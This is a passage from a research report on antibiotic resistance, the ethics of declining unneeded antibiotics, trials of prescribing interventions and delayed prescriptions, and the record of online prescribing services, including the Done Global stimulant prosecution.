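| Shrestha and colleagues, broad-spectrum penicillin, United States | Five bacteria, present burden, part of the cost due to human use | $9.30 (range $1.10 to $27.40) |
| The same, Thailand | As above, with more deaths per person but lower output per head | $10.40 (range $2.90 to $32.20) |
| A 2003 estimate by Elbasha, cited by Shrestha and colleagues, for amoxicillin in the United States | Economic loss from overtreatment | $35 |
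| *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing*, worldwide average | Projected global losses, all due to human prescriptions | $357 |

Shrestha and colleagues' estimate is the better starting point for a mild infection in a rich country, because they at least try to separate human use from other causes and they use that country's own death rates. A cost of around $10 is plausible, but the true figure could lie well outside their range. According to the study of the diagnostic test, economists have no agreed method for estimating this cost.

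### Why one more course may cost more or less than the average

All of these estimates are averages, a total cost divided by the number of courses. A patient deciding whether to take an antibiotic needs to know what one more course would add, which can be quite different. If some resistance would persist even after everyone stopped taking antibiotics, the average includes harm that today's courses didn't cause. One more course of a drug that most bacteria already resist may do little further damage. But a course of a drug that still works nearly everywhere could help start a problem that would cost a great deal later, and an average based on the present burden doesn't include that later cost.

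A healthy adult who lives alone has fewer chances to pass on resistant bacteria than someone about to enter a hospital ward. But Jamrozik and Heriot think that most resistance probably comes from very large numbers of people taking an occasional course of antibiotics at home for a minor illness.

Local data leave it unclear whether practices that prescribe more antibiotics see more resistance. *Practice-Level Association between Antibiotic Prescribing and Resistance* compared 17 primary care practices. The lowest-prescribing group averaged 142 courses per 1,000 patients a year, and the highest averaged 344. The percentage of urine samples with resistant bacteria was no higher in practices that prescribed more. These practices did have more resistant samples per registered patient, but this could partly reflect how many samples each practice sent to the laboratory. With only 17 practices,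 the study could also have missed a modest effect.

### The objection that one course makes no difference

A patient may accept all of this and still argue that a single course changes nothing. Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *Antimicrobial Footprints, Fairness, and Collective Harm*, calls this the impotence objection. If one person's restraint has no measurable effect, it is hard to explain why that person has a duty to refrain.

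Giubilini replies with the tragedy of the commons, an idea that the ecologist Garrett Hardin illustrated in 1968 with herdsmen who share a pasture. Each herdsman gains by adding cattle and does little damage alone, but together they ruin the grazing for everyone. Antibiotics are similar because every use, even an appropriate one, can make them less effective in future (Weldon, 2024, *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*). Giubilini adds that a single course usually does negligible harm, but occasionally the patient passes a resistant strain to someone who becomes seriously ill.

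If human prescriptions caused all 1.14 million deaths attributed to antibiotic resistance in 2021, then at 8 billion courses a year, the risk would be roughly one death per 7,000 courses. The real risk from a course in a rich country must be lower, because farming and sanitation also play a part and most of these deaths happen in poorer places. If it were a tenth as high, 70,000 unneeded courses would cause about one death.

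Besides the argument from probability, Giubilini argues that people with a mild infection that will clear up by itself have a duty to go without antibiotics, because they lose little and the benefit to others is potentially large. Giubilini also argues that they should do their fair share to keep antibiotics effective for everyone, even if their own share makes no visible difference. On this basis, Giubilini proposes that rich countries tax antibiotics for mild infections in otherwise healthy people.

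Schwenkenbecher is less convinced by the appeal to fairness. The philosopher Garrett Cullity holds that people who don't contribute act unfairly only if the group has agreed on a scheme through a reasonable procedure, and Schwenkenbecher finds no such scheme for voluntary cuts in antibiotic use. But this objection is weaker for a patient who lies to a doctor, because Schwenkenbecher accepts that democratic legislation can count as an agreed scheme, and in a democracy the prescription requirement is such a law.

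Schwenkenbecher thinks an argument from collective harm works better. On this view, people act wrongly when they knowingly contribute to a combined harm, even if no single contribution matters. But two leading versions, by Derek Parfit and Elizabeth Cripps, apply only to people who know that the combined effect is harmful and that enough others are doing the same. Schwenkenbecher doubts that most antibiotic users know this. Oddly, these versions imply that a user has a stronger duty to avoid unneeded antibiotics after an assistant has explained resistance.

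Jamrozik and Heriot question whether the commons is the right model. A herdsman gains from each extra cow, but a patient gains nothing from an antibiotic that doesn't work, and bears much of the harm personally. They estimate that almost a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals offer no benefit. In those cases the patient's interests don't conflict with the public's, and the patient has a good reason to decline the drug even if taking it would have no effect on others. The impotence objection matters more for an illness such as a streptococcal sore throat, where a patient who declines the drug gives up real relief.

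The objection is also much weaker for an AI assistant than for a patient, because an assistant gives similar advice to many people. Suppose it helped 100,000 adults with ordinary sinusitis get an antibiotic they would not otherwise have taken. Based on Cochrane's figures, about 5,300 of them would recover faster and 12,500 would have side effects. At $9.30 a course, the resistance would cost about $930,000.

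### People who die for lack of antibiotics

Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. They estimate that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which include many of the hardest bacteria to treat, would prevent about 11 million. The larger figure includes better hospital care as well as access to medicines, so it doesn't measure how many people die only because they can't get an antibiotic. But it shows that using fewer antibiotics everywhere would be a bad goal.

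Giubilini limits the proposed tax to rich countries for this reason. Antibiotic use has grown quickly in poorer countries, but in most of them it is still lower per person than in rich ones, and many people can't get treatment. Individual circumstances also differ. The Ethics Blog (2021) summarises work by Mirko Ancillotti, who points out that some people live far from a hospital but can easily buy antibiotics without a prescription, and others can't afford to stay at home when they are ill. Telling such people to use antibiotics responsibly achieves little if they have no good way to find out whether they need them.

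Too much caution can also harm patients in rich countries. The trials that found little benefit in sinusitis involved mostly healthy adults with uncomplicated illness. Their results don't apply to someone with a spreading infection or a weakened immune system, or to the woman in case D, whose past tests confirmed bacterial infections. If she has another one, the benefit of an antibiotic to her probably outweighs the harm to others, and an assistant that discouraged her from asking for it would be misusing the evidence on resistance.

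## How can an unneeded antibiotic be refused without failing the patient?

In trials, doctors in ordinary outpatient care have prescribed fewer antibiotics for coughs, colds and sore throats without making patients noticeably sicker. Several trials did this by showing doctors how their prescribing compared with their colleagues', or by training them to explain their decisions. A doctor who is unsure, or whose patient is worried, can also write a delayed prescription, which the patient uses only if the illness gets worse or does not improve. The main remaining concern is rare complications, which most of the trials were too small to measure.

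### Making doctors account for their prescribing

One trial enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers counted antibiotic prescriptions for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, illnesses that should not be treated with antibiotics under clinical guidelines. They educated every clinician about the guidelines, then randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all of three methods for 18 months. The first prompted clinicians to type a reason into the patient's record when they prescribed an antibiotic. The second used regular emails to compare their prescribing rate with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unneeded antibiotics. The third showed them an on-screen list of other treatments.

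| Method | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points with education alone, perhaps because the clinicians knew researchers were watching. Written justification lowered it by 7 points more than education alone did, and peer comparison by 5 points more. The suggested alternatives also seemed to lower it by 5 points more, but chance could explain that difference.

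Unneeded prescribing rose again in the year after the trial ended, partly undoing the improvement, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report on the follow-up. Only the clinicians who had received the peer comparison were still doing better than the control group.

A much cheaper version of peer comparison worked across England. In *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016) identified 1,581 practices whose prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every doctor in half of them, saying that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of its neighbours. She suggested that they give advice on self-care, offer delayed prescriptions and discuss the problem with colleagues. Over the next six months, the practices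 that received the letter issued 3.3% fewer antibiotics than the others, or about 73,000 fewer items, at a printing and postage cost of 6p for each item avoided.

An assistant can't send the doctor a league table, but it could borrow the idea of written justification by suggesting that the patient ask why the doctor thinks an antibiotic will help. None of these researchers tested whether a patient's question has the same effect as an on-screen prompt, but the question is honest and the answer is useful to the patient either way.

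### Teaching doctors to explain

*Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a review of 17 randomised trials published between 2005 and 2016, found that communication training and rapid tests in the clinic were the most effective ways to cut prescribing. Twelve of the trials reported a statistically significant reduction, but only six cut prescribing by the 10 percentage points that the reviewers considered important.

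*Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care for Respiratory Illness* (Kronman, Gerber and colleagues, 2020) tested a programme of training and feedback at 19 American children's practices. The practices joined at staggered dates so that visits before the programme could serve as the comparison. The 57 clinicians received online lessons on talking to parents and choosing antibiotics, and reports comparing their prescribing with that of the lowest prescribers. In an analysis of 72,723 visits, the probability of an antibiotic prescription was 7% lower in the months after the programme ended than before it began, and 40% lower for viral illnesses. The overall reduction is smaller partly because it includes ear infections and strep throat, for which an antibiotic is often the right treatment.

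It is unclear how much the communication lessons contributed to this. Sixteen clinicians didn't complete the training, and 14 of them watched none of it, yet their prescribing for viral illnesses fell at least as much as everyone else's. They had all received the feedback reports, which may have been enough to cause the drop. The clinicians who finished the training did better in one respect, since they also prescribed second-choice antibiotics less often. But they chose to finish it and may have been more conscientious to begin with.

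Trials that separated training from feedback give clearer support. Kronman and colleagues cite a study of 246 European practices in which online communication training alone reduced prescribing to adults by 9%. In a 2024 trial, *Effects of C-reactive protein rapid testing and communication skills training*, some doctors treating patients with a cough received communication training, some were given a blood test for inflammation to use with patients, and some received both. Patients tended to take fewer antibiotics in all groups, but the reduction was statistically significant only with communication training. Patients recovered as well as before and were no less satisfied.

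A test result may achieve little if nobody explains it. *Rapid Respiratory Microbiological Point-of-Care Testing and Antibiotic Use in Primary Care* (Hay, Abbs and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 552 patients in south-west England to usual care or to a swab test that could identify 19 viruses and four kinds of bacteria in about 45 minutes. The researchers deliberately gave clinicians no guidance on how to act on the results or discuss them with patients. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 45% of patients in each group.

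Clinicians did prescribe less often when the test found a virus. The overall rate didn't change, so they must have prescribed more often when it found none, although a negative result could not rule out the many bacteria the test didn't cover. The test also made no detectable difference when the patient thought antibiotics might be necessary and the clinician disagreed. An assistant that interprets a user's test results could easily make the same mistake of treating the absence of a virus as evidence that an antibiotic is needed.

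### How a delayed prescription works

With a delayed prescription, the doctor decides the patient does not need an antibiotic now but makes one available for later. The patient waits an agreed time, often about three days, and takes the antibiotic only if the illness has worsened or has not started to improve. Some doctors hand over the prescription and trust the patient to wait. Others put a later date on it, leave it at reception or ask the patient to phone for it.

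*Delayed antibiotic prescribing strategies for respiratory tract infections in primary care* (Little, Moore and colleagues, 2014) compared these arrangements among 889 patients at 25 British practices. Clinicians judged that 333 needed antibiotics immediately. The researchers randomly assigned the other 556 to one of the four kinds of delay or, from partway through the trial, to no prescription.

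| Arrangement | Took antibiotics | Symptom severity on days 2 to 4 (0 to 6) | Believed strongly in antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 26% | 1.62 | 71% |
| Phone the practice to ask for one | 37% | 1.60 | 74% |
| Post-dated prescription | 37% | 1.82 | 73% |
| Collect it from the practice | 33% | 1.68 | 72% |
| Prescription in hand, with advice to wait | 39% | 1.75 | 66% |
| Immediate antibiotics (not randomised) | 97% | 1.76 | 93% |

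Symptoms were about equally severe in every group. The patients who took antibiotics straight away believed in them most strongly but recovered no faster than the rest. They may have already believed in antibiotics and pressed for them, or they may have credited the drug with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

A delayed prescription therefore prevents many courses of antibiotics if the doctor would otherwise have prescribed them immediately, but it may add some if the doctor would have prescribed nothing. On these figures, it lowers total antibiotic use as long as more than about 15% of the patients who get one would otherwise have received an immediate prescription. A user who opens the appointment by asking for a delayed prescription might get one from a doctor who had planned to give none. It is safer for an assistant to suggest it as a response to an offer of immediate antibiotics,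 or for a user with a real reason to fear being unable to return.

### Whom delay suits

*Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* (Stuart, Hounkpatin and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis, pooled the individual records of 55,682 patients from nine randomised trials and four observational studies. A few days after the appointment, patients with delayed prescriptions had symptoms almost exactly as severe as those of patients who received immediate antibiotics or none. This held for patients with a fever, lung disease or worse symptoms at the start. Children under five did slightly worse with a delay than with immediate antibiotics, by a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 6.

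Symptoms lasted slightly longer with a delayed prescription, averaging 11.4 days compared with 10.9 days with an immediate one. In the randomised trials alone, the difference was about a day and a half. An older trial of children with sore throats in Jordan also strongly favoured immediate treatment. Stuart and colleagues could not obtain its individual records, and including its published figures would have made their main result less favourable to delay.

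Compared with no prescription, delayed prescriptions slightly increased satisfaction and reduced the share of patients who came back with the same or a worse illness from 17% to 13%. Fewer return visits help patients who struggle to get an appointment and practices that have few to offer.

The traveller in Case A looks like a good candidate for a delayed prescription, because the fear of getting worse far from a doctor is reasonable. But the doctor needs to set a waiting time that fits the illness. Over a third of untreated sinus infections last longer than two weeks, so a traveller who waits just three days may well still be in pain and take an antibiotic for an illness that would have cleared up by itself.

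Delay is unsuitable for people who may already be seriously ill. Little and colleagues excluded patients who needed hospital care, had a known immune deficiency, or were pregnant or breastfeeding. All of these studies were of respiratory infections, so they are no guide to the bladder infections of the woman in case D.

### What a good refusal contains

A patient who goes home without an antibiotic still needs the doctor to explain what the examination found, offer a way to relieve the symptoms, estimate how long the illness will last, and list the signs that should bring them back. Researchers have mostly tested these steps as part of larger packages. *A Cluster Randomized Trial of Bundled Interventions to Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Use*, for example, tested education, a decision tool, deferred prescriptions and monthly feedback together in Qatar. Testing a package can show whether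 prescribing falls, but not which part was responsible.

Explaining the findings is the best-supported way to refuse an unneeded antibiotic, but the evidence is indirect. Communication training reduced prescribing in trials that tested it alone. Hay and colleagues supplied swab results without such training, and this did not reduce prescribing. Explanation can also give worried parents the reassurance many came for.

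Researchers have tested advice on symptom relief separately, but its value remains uncertain. The on-screen list of alternatives in the American trial had no clear effect on prescribing. Little and colleagues randomly varied the advice patients received on whether to take ibuprofen, paracetamol or both, whether to take them regularly or only when needed, and whether to inhale steam. Everyone received some advice about painkillers, so the trial could not show whether such advice is better than none. Symptom relief is still worth offering because pain itself warrants treatment.

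None of these trials isolated the effect of telling patients how long they will be ill. The argument for telling them is that people often underestimate how long it will take to recover. In the pooled records, symptoms lasted about 11 days after the appointment, whichever approach the doctor took. A patient who expects to recover in three days will reasonably think on day five that something has gone wrong. Stuart and colleagues discussed their results with ten people who had had respiratory infections, and almost all of them wanted doctors to explain better that these illnesses clear up by themselves.

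The same group warned that some patients would find it hard to judge their own symptoms and need clear guidance on when to take the antibiotic. "Come back if you get worse" is too vague for them. Someone with a sinus infection should know to seek urgent help for swelling around an eye, and someone with a cough for trouble breathing. These trials did not test such warnings separately either, but the warnings are for safety and would be worth giving even if they had no effect on prescribing.

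### Did complications rise where prescribing fell?

The studies found no clear rise in complications, but they can't exclude a small one. In the pooled records, 0.4% of patients with a delayed prescription later went into hospital or died, compared with 0.6% of those with no prescription. In the comparison with immediate antibiotics, the figures were 0.6% for delay and 0.8% for immediate treatment, and chance could explain both differences.

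Most of these patients came from observational studies, in which doctors chose each patient's treatment. More than half came from one study, Little, Stuart and colleagues (2017), *Antibiotic prescription strategies and adverse outcome for uncomplicated lower respiratory tract infections*, which followed 28,883 British patients with chest infections. Doctors tend to give immediate antibiotics to the sickest patients, which makes antibiotics look more dangerous than they are. The researchers adjusted for this as far as their data allowed. The randomised trials avoid this problem but are small, with 1,369 patients in total. Complications in those trials were about as common with delayed as with immediate antibiotics (1.0% and 0.9%), but the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 60% in the odds of complications to a fourfold increase.

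The evidence also depends heavily on one team. *Effects of antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infection on future consultations*, a review that included three randomised trials, notes that the same group of British researchers conducted all three.

Large campaigns could reveal rarer harms, but only if someone looks for them. Hallsworth and colleagues did not measure patients' health, so they can't say whether anyone was harmed by going without the 73,000 items. It is somewhat reassuring that the letters clearly reduced prescriptions only for penicillins and macrolides, the two groups of antibiotics that doctors usually prescribe for upper respiratory infections.

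Serious complications will probably increase somewhat if prescribing falls far enough, because antibiotics prevent a few of them. Small trials would miss these cases. Orbital cellulitis occurs in 5 of every 10,000 sinus infections, so a trial of 1,000 children would probably include one case or none. Doctors can make sure that the rare patient who gets worse returns quickly by explaining the warning signs, so an assistant should be most careful to repeat that part of a refusal.

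### Informing patients directly

General information aimed at patients has done little to reduce antibiotic prescribing. In the second half of their trial, Hallsworth and colleagues sent half of the practices posters and leaflets warning that taking antibiotics unnecessarily makes them less likely to work when needed. Prescribing did not fall, and in the first month it was slightly higher than in the other practices.

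Digital versions have not yet been shown to do better. In *An Evidence-Based Serious Game App for Public Education on Antibiotic Use*, Huang, Ow and colleagues (2024) set out to test in Singapore whether a phone game could improve players' knowledge of antibiotics and their attitudes to them. Better knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will ask for fewer antibiotics when they are sick.

A larger British trial did count antibiotic courses. *Nasal sprays and a behavioural intervention for respiratory tract infections* (Little, Vennik and colleagues, 2026) followed 13,799 adults who had frequent infections or a condition that put them at higher risk. Some got access to a website that encouraged exercise and stress management, some got one of two nasal sprays, and others got usual care. After a year, the website group reported about as many antibiotic courses as the usual-care group. The saline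 spray group reported roughly 16% fewer courses, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and about four fewer days of illness. The website taught people how to avoid infections, not how to decide about antibiotics, so its result provides little evidence about whether a chatbot that explains a refusal would reduce antibiotic use.

Unlike a poster, an assistant can respond to the user's own illness, and the user can return to it on day five, still coughing and less sure of what the doctor said. It can then go through the warning signs and compare the illness with its expected course. But it can't listen to a chest, and a user with a delayed prescription may want it to decide whether to start the tablets. It should follow the doctor's instructions, and send the user back to the practice if those instructions don't fit what has happened since.

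## What happened when prescriptions became easy to get online?

Easier online prescribing worked well for some medicines and badly for others. Studies of contraceptive pills, abortion medicines and treatment for opioid addiction found few safety problems. But one online company's doctors gave children antibiotics for viral illnesses far more often than ordinary practices did, and in July 2026 an American court sentenced the founder of another company to six years in prison over illegal stimulant prescriptions. The results seem to have depended mostly on how the company made its money, whether anyone followed up with the patient, and how much harm the drug could do. False stories from patients seem to have mattered less than these factors, because the worst companies also prescribed to people who told the truth and did not qualify.

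The growth of these services is the closest thing there is to an experiment in relaxing a prescription requirement, but a rough one. Patients chose where to go, so those who went online may have differed from those who didn't. Researchers also measured different things for different drugs, such as whether antibiotic prescriptions followed guidelines and how often abortion patients had complications.

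### Antibiotics from an unfamiliar doctor

In 2019 the paediatrician Kristin Ray and colleagues compared three places where American children got care for coughs, earaches and sore throats. They used insurance claims from 2015 and 2016 and matched the visits on age, region, diagnosis and other characteristics. CIDRAP News' *Study finds high rate of antibiotic prescribing in kids' telemedicine visits* reports the results.

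| Result | Online company | Urgent care centre | Primary care practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed, all visits | 52% | 42% | 31% |
| Antibiotic prescribed, viral illness | 56% | 34% | 20% |
| Treatment followed guidelines | 59% | 67% | 78% |

The online doctors prescribed antibiotics at least as often for viral illnesses as they did overall, so their diagnosis seems to have made little difference. Ray and colleagues thought uncertainty might explain this. An online doctor can't look into an ear or swab a throat, and a small child can't describe the pain. Without the child's medical records or an earlier relationship with the family, the doctor may prescribe "just to be safe".

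The study covered one insurer and one online company, and the insurance claims did not show how ill the children were or what their parents expected. The results may also differ for adults. CIDRAP News cites a 2015 study in which online doctors prescribed antibiotics to 58% of adults with respiratory infections, close to the 55% at doctors' offices.

### Why a child's own practice does better on video

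The online visits in the 2019 comparison took place both on a screen and with a stranger, so either could have caused the difference. Researchers could separate the two after the pandemic made video appointments common at ordinary practices. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared about 14,000 remote visits at primary care practices with a similar number at online companies, all in 2022. Children got antibiotics after 29% of the primary care visits and 37% of the company visits.

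The gap came almost entirely from differences in diagnosis. In both settings, about one visit in five ended with treatment that did not fit the recorded diagnosis. But the companies' doctors diagnosed an illness that might need an antibiotic in 28% of visits, compared with 19% for primary care doctors. In particular, the companies' doctors recorded more sinusitis and ear infections.

The children who went to the companies may really have had more bacterial infections, or some doctors may have recorded a bacterial infection to justify a prescription. Insurance claims can't distinguish the two. Although the companies' patients got more antibiotics, 8% of them had another visit for the same kind of illness within two days, compared with 5% of the primary care patients.

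A second comparison was between remote and in-person visits to the same type of practice. *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* (Ray, Wittman and colleagues, 2026) examined 449,630 children's visits to 694 American practices in 2023. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 35% of remote visits and 47% of in-person visits, after adjustment for differences between the patients. This suggests that seeing patients remotely does not in itself cause overprescribing.

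But video did change what the doctors diagnosed. They recorded an ear infection in 11% of remote visits and 26% of visits in person, perhaps because they were reluctant to diagnose an ear they couldn't see. They recorded sinusitis, which doctors usually diagnose from symptoms, in 15% of remote visits and 5% of visits in person. The traveller in Case A is therefore asking about one of the illnesses for which wording could matter most online.

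It is less clear whether the remote doctors missed anything. Within two weeks, 14.5% of the remote patients came back, compared with 8.6% of those seen in person. CIDRAP News' *Telemedicine offered by familiar providers linked to lower antibiotic prescribing in kids* took the follow-up figures as a sign that nothing was missed, because this difference was not statistically significant, though it only just fell short. Some of the return visits may have been planned, since a doctor who is unsure on video can ask to see the child the next day. Later antibiotic prescriptions were about equally common in both groups, which is more reassuring.

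Being able to arrange that second visit may be one of the main advantages of a familiar practice, because a doctor who can examine the child the next day has less reason to prescribe an antibiotic right away. Wittman and colleagues also mention the practice's records, its continuing relationship with the family, and its doctors' experience of treating children in person. They cite an earlier study in which the same emergency clinicians prescribed antibiotics at similar rates in person and by video. None of these studies isolates a single cause, but together they suggest that the service around the doctor matters more than the video link.

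Research on other kinds of remote care is also mixed. *Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care*, a review of published studies, found eight original studies that discussed antibiotics. Four reported similar or lower prescribing in virtual care than in person, and one reported higher prescribing. In one health care organisation, doctors prescribed antibiotics less often for sinusitis by text message and telephone than face to face, but about equally often for urinary infections. That gives the woman in case D no particular reason to expect that a prescription would be easier or harder to get online.

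Most of the research is American, which may make online prescribing look worse than it is elsewhere. *Antibiotic Prescription Rates After eVisits Versus Office Visits in Primary Care*, a Swedish study of appointments by written chat, notes that the American system is more market-driven and rewards high patient satisfaction, and suggests this as a possible reason for the higher antibiotic use there.

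### What ratings reward

Online companies usually ask patients to rate the doctor as soon as the appointment ends. In 2018 Kathryn Martinez and colleagues studied 8,437 patients with respiratory infections who used one American service. NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018) reports that 66% received an antibiotic, and the rate for individual doctors ranged from 19% to 90%. A range that wide is hard to explain by differences in the patients' illnesses. Doctors who prescribed antibiotics more often tended to have better ratings, with a correlation of 0.41.

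In the same study, about 90% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with 86% of those who got some other medicine and 72% of those who got no prescription (Advisory Board, 2018). Since patients who got other medicines were nearly as satisfied as those who got antibiotics, many may have wanted relief or a sign that the doctor took them seriously. In the older study of American paediatricians, by contrast, parents who expected antibiotics and didn't get them were no less satisfied. Parents who have known a doctor for years may be more forgiving than patients who have just paid for nine minutes with a doctor they don't know.

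A company can weaken this incentive. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) studied Included Health, an American firm that trains new clinicians in antibiotic stewardship, including role play on how to explain that an antibiotic won't help. Its clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 15% of 47,695 rated video visits for colds and bronchitis.

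| What the patient received | Five-star ratings, Martinez and colleagues (2013 to 2016) | Five-star ratings, Kambam and colleagues (2021 to 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% |
| Another medicine | 86% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

The ratings penalty for prescribing nothing was much smaller at Included Health, about 5 percentage points instead of 18. Still, 2.4% of patients without a prescription gave the doctor one star, compared with 0.1% of those who got an antibiotic. Kambam and colleagues found that each extra minute of conversation slightly raised the odds of a top rating, whether or not the patient got a prescription.

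It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training. The study had no untrained comparison group, several of the researchers worked for the company, and the two columns cover different firms, years and mixes of illness. Clinicians still prescribed antibiotics to 30% of patients with bronchitis, although the researchers considered antibiotics never warranted for that condition. The study also left out sinusitis, so it couldn't detect doctors who changed the diagnosis to make an antibiotic look appropriate.

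A larger American programme has promoted antibiotic stewardship at 522 telemedicine practices through webinars, advisers and reports that compare each practice's prescribing. So far, Keller, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) have reported what participants said in interviews. Clinicians still worried about patient satisfaction and the limits of remote examinations. They found communication aids and their own prescribing data useful, but interviews can't show whether they prescribed fewer antibiotics.

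### Stimulants and the Done case

American law generally requires a clinician to see a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug online. The government suspended this requirement in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and companies were soon advertising quick online assessments for ADHD. The best-documented failure is that of Done Global, a California company that charged a monthly subscription.

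In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the digital health company's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to defraud insurers. The jury also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. On July 7, 2026, the court sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million. The official IRS release, *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), puts the total at more than 37 million pills of Adderall, a common stimulant.

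According to the evidence at trial, the company removed nearly every check on prescriptions. It spent over $40 million on social media advertising, some of which led people with ordinary inattentiveness or other mental health conditions to think they had ADHD. First appointments lasted at most half as long as a typical examination. Managers pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD and prescribe stimulants even when they did not believe the patient had it. The company fired clinicians who refused, or did not hire them in the first place.

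After the first appointment, software generated a message saying that the patient wanted a refill, and a prescriber signed it. Newsome explains in *ADHD Undone* that Done paid clinicians by the refill, not by the visit. Some earned up to $60,000 a month by signing a prescription every 30 seconds. Brody personally prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people, about 60 per person, without evaluating anyone or opening any patient records. According to the IRS release, some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and refills continued during involuntary psychiatric stays and after patients had died. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn the company about prescriptions to their children and been ignored.

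Patients hardly needed to lie to get stimulants from Done. Much of the deception came from the company, which misled the public through its advertising and then other gatekeepers. It told insurers that it used the standard diagnostic criteria and urine drug tests, and that patients had already tried other medicines without success. Insurers paid about $12.3 million as a result. When pharmacy chains began to block its prescriptions, the company falsely claimed to have strict safeguards, and its founder, Ruthia He, set up a second business to get around the blocks.

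This is the prosecution's account after it won, so it concentrates on the worst conduct. We also can't tell from the total of 37 million pills how many went to people who had ADHD and benefited from treatment. Those patients suffered when the company got into trouble. After the arrests in June 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 adults could lose access to their medicine and some might turn to dangerous counterfeit pills.

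In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Done Global itself and a Florida medical practice. The Justice Department alleged that the company had obtained over $100 million through the scheme.

Cerebral, a larger online mental health company, got a much lighter penalty. In November 2024 it agreed to pay more than $3.6 million to settle a federal investigation into business practices that had encouraged the unauthorised distribution of controlled drugs. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the company if it kept to the terms. Much like Done, Cerebral had treated stimulant prescriptions partly as a way to keep customers. Because the case was settled without a trial, less is publicly known about what happened inside the company.

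These cases show why the choice of clinic matters for the student in case B. A student who honestly described trouble concentrating before exams could have gotten a diagnosis and a monthly supply of stimulants from a company like Done. An assistant that only helped the student word that account would have done little to protect them.

### Testosterone, weight-loss drugs and missing records

In *Guideline-Discordant Care Among Direct-to-Consumer Testosterone Therapy Platforms* (2022), Dubin, Jesse and colleagues posed as the same patient at seven online testosterone clinics. The patient was a man in his thirties who hoped to have children and whose blood tests showed a normal testosterone level. Guidelines advise against treating men with normal levels, because extra testosterone does little for them, and men who want children, because it can stop them from producing sperm. Six of the seven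 clinics offered him treatment anyway.

Seven companies are too few to estimate how common this is, and one invented patient can't represent everyone who applies. Even so, the experiment is useful because the clinics prescribed despite receiving an accurate laboratory result that should have led them to refuse. Better checks on patients' honesty would not have prevented this.

Online prescribing of weight-loss drugs has a different weakness, which is that customers can easily type a false weight into a form. The newest of these drugs, GLP-1 drugs, reduce appetite, and prescribers normally restrict them to people above a certain body mass index (weight in relation to height). In February 2025 Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, told online pharmacies to stop relying on a questionnaire alone for these drugs and to verify the person's measurements independently,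 for example on a video call or from the family doctor's records. This check directly targets false measurements and takes an honest patient only a few minutes.

Advertising is a second concern. *Online Advertising of Compounded Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists* (Chetty et al., 2025) examined websites selling pharmacy-mixed versions of these drugs, which American regulators have not approved. Many of the sites gave no information about side effects. Neither this study nor the British rule shows how online customers fared compared with patients who got the same drugs from a family doctor.

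Even an appropriate prescription can cause harm if the patient's other clinicians don't know about it. *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026) describes an elderly man whose blood pressure kept falling. His primary care provider, Chad Wittekind, adjusted his medicines for weeks. He learned only after many questions and appointments that the man was taking an erectile dysfunction drug from a telehealth website. The man had not mentioned the drug, which can lower blood pressure.

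One case can't show how often this happens. An assistant that helps someone order a medicine online can guard against it by reminding them to give the online prescriber a complete list of their medicines and to tell their regular doctor about the new one. Many people feel awkward about raising an erection problem or a weight-loss drug, so it would also be useful to help them write a plain, truthful sentence for the doctor.

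### Contraception, abortion and opioid addiction

Online contraceptive services did much better in a similar test. In *A Study of Telecontraception* (Jain, Schwarz and Mehrotra, 2019), trained patients approached nine American companies. In 45 of the visits, the patient reported something that made pills with oestrogen unsafe for her, such as high blood pressure or a certain kind of migraine. The companies prescribed the unsafe pills in three of those visits, or 7%.

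The patients in this test reported their risks truthfully, so the test shows how well the services handled honest answers. A woman who hid her migraines would probably have got the pills, but she would have gained little, because the danger is to herself and safer kinds of contraceptive are available. One of these, an oestrogen-free pill, is low-risk enough that American pharmacies now sell it without a prescription. The woman in Case C could reasonably use an online service like these, though she would need a recent blood pressure reading, which many pharmacies can provide.

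Abortion medicines are unsafe to rely on in a pregnancy outside the womb and less suitable late in pregnancy, so supplying them at a distance could be riskier. *Effectiveness and safety of telehealth medication abortion in the USA* (Upadhyay, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) followed patients of three virtual clinics. Among 6,034 abortions, 97.7% were complete without any known further treatment, and 0.25% of patients had a serious complication. These rates are similar to those for abortions after in-person visits.

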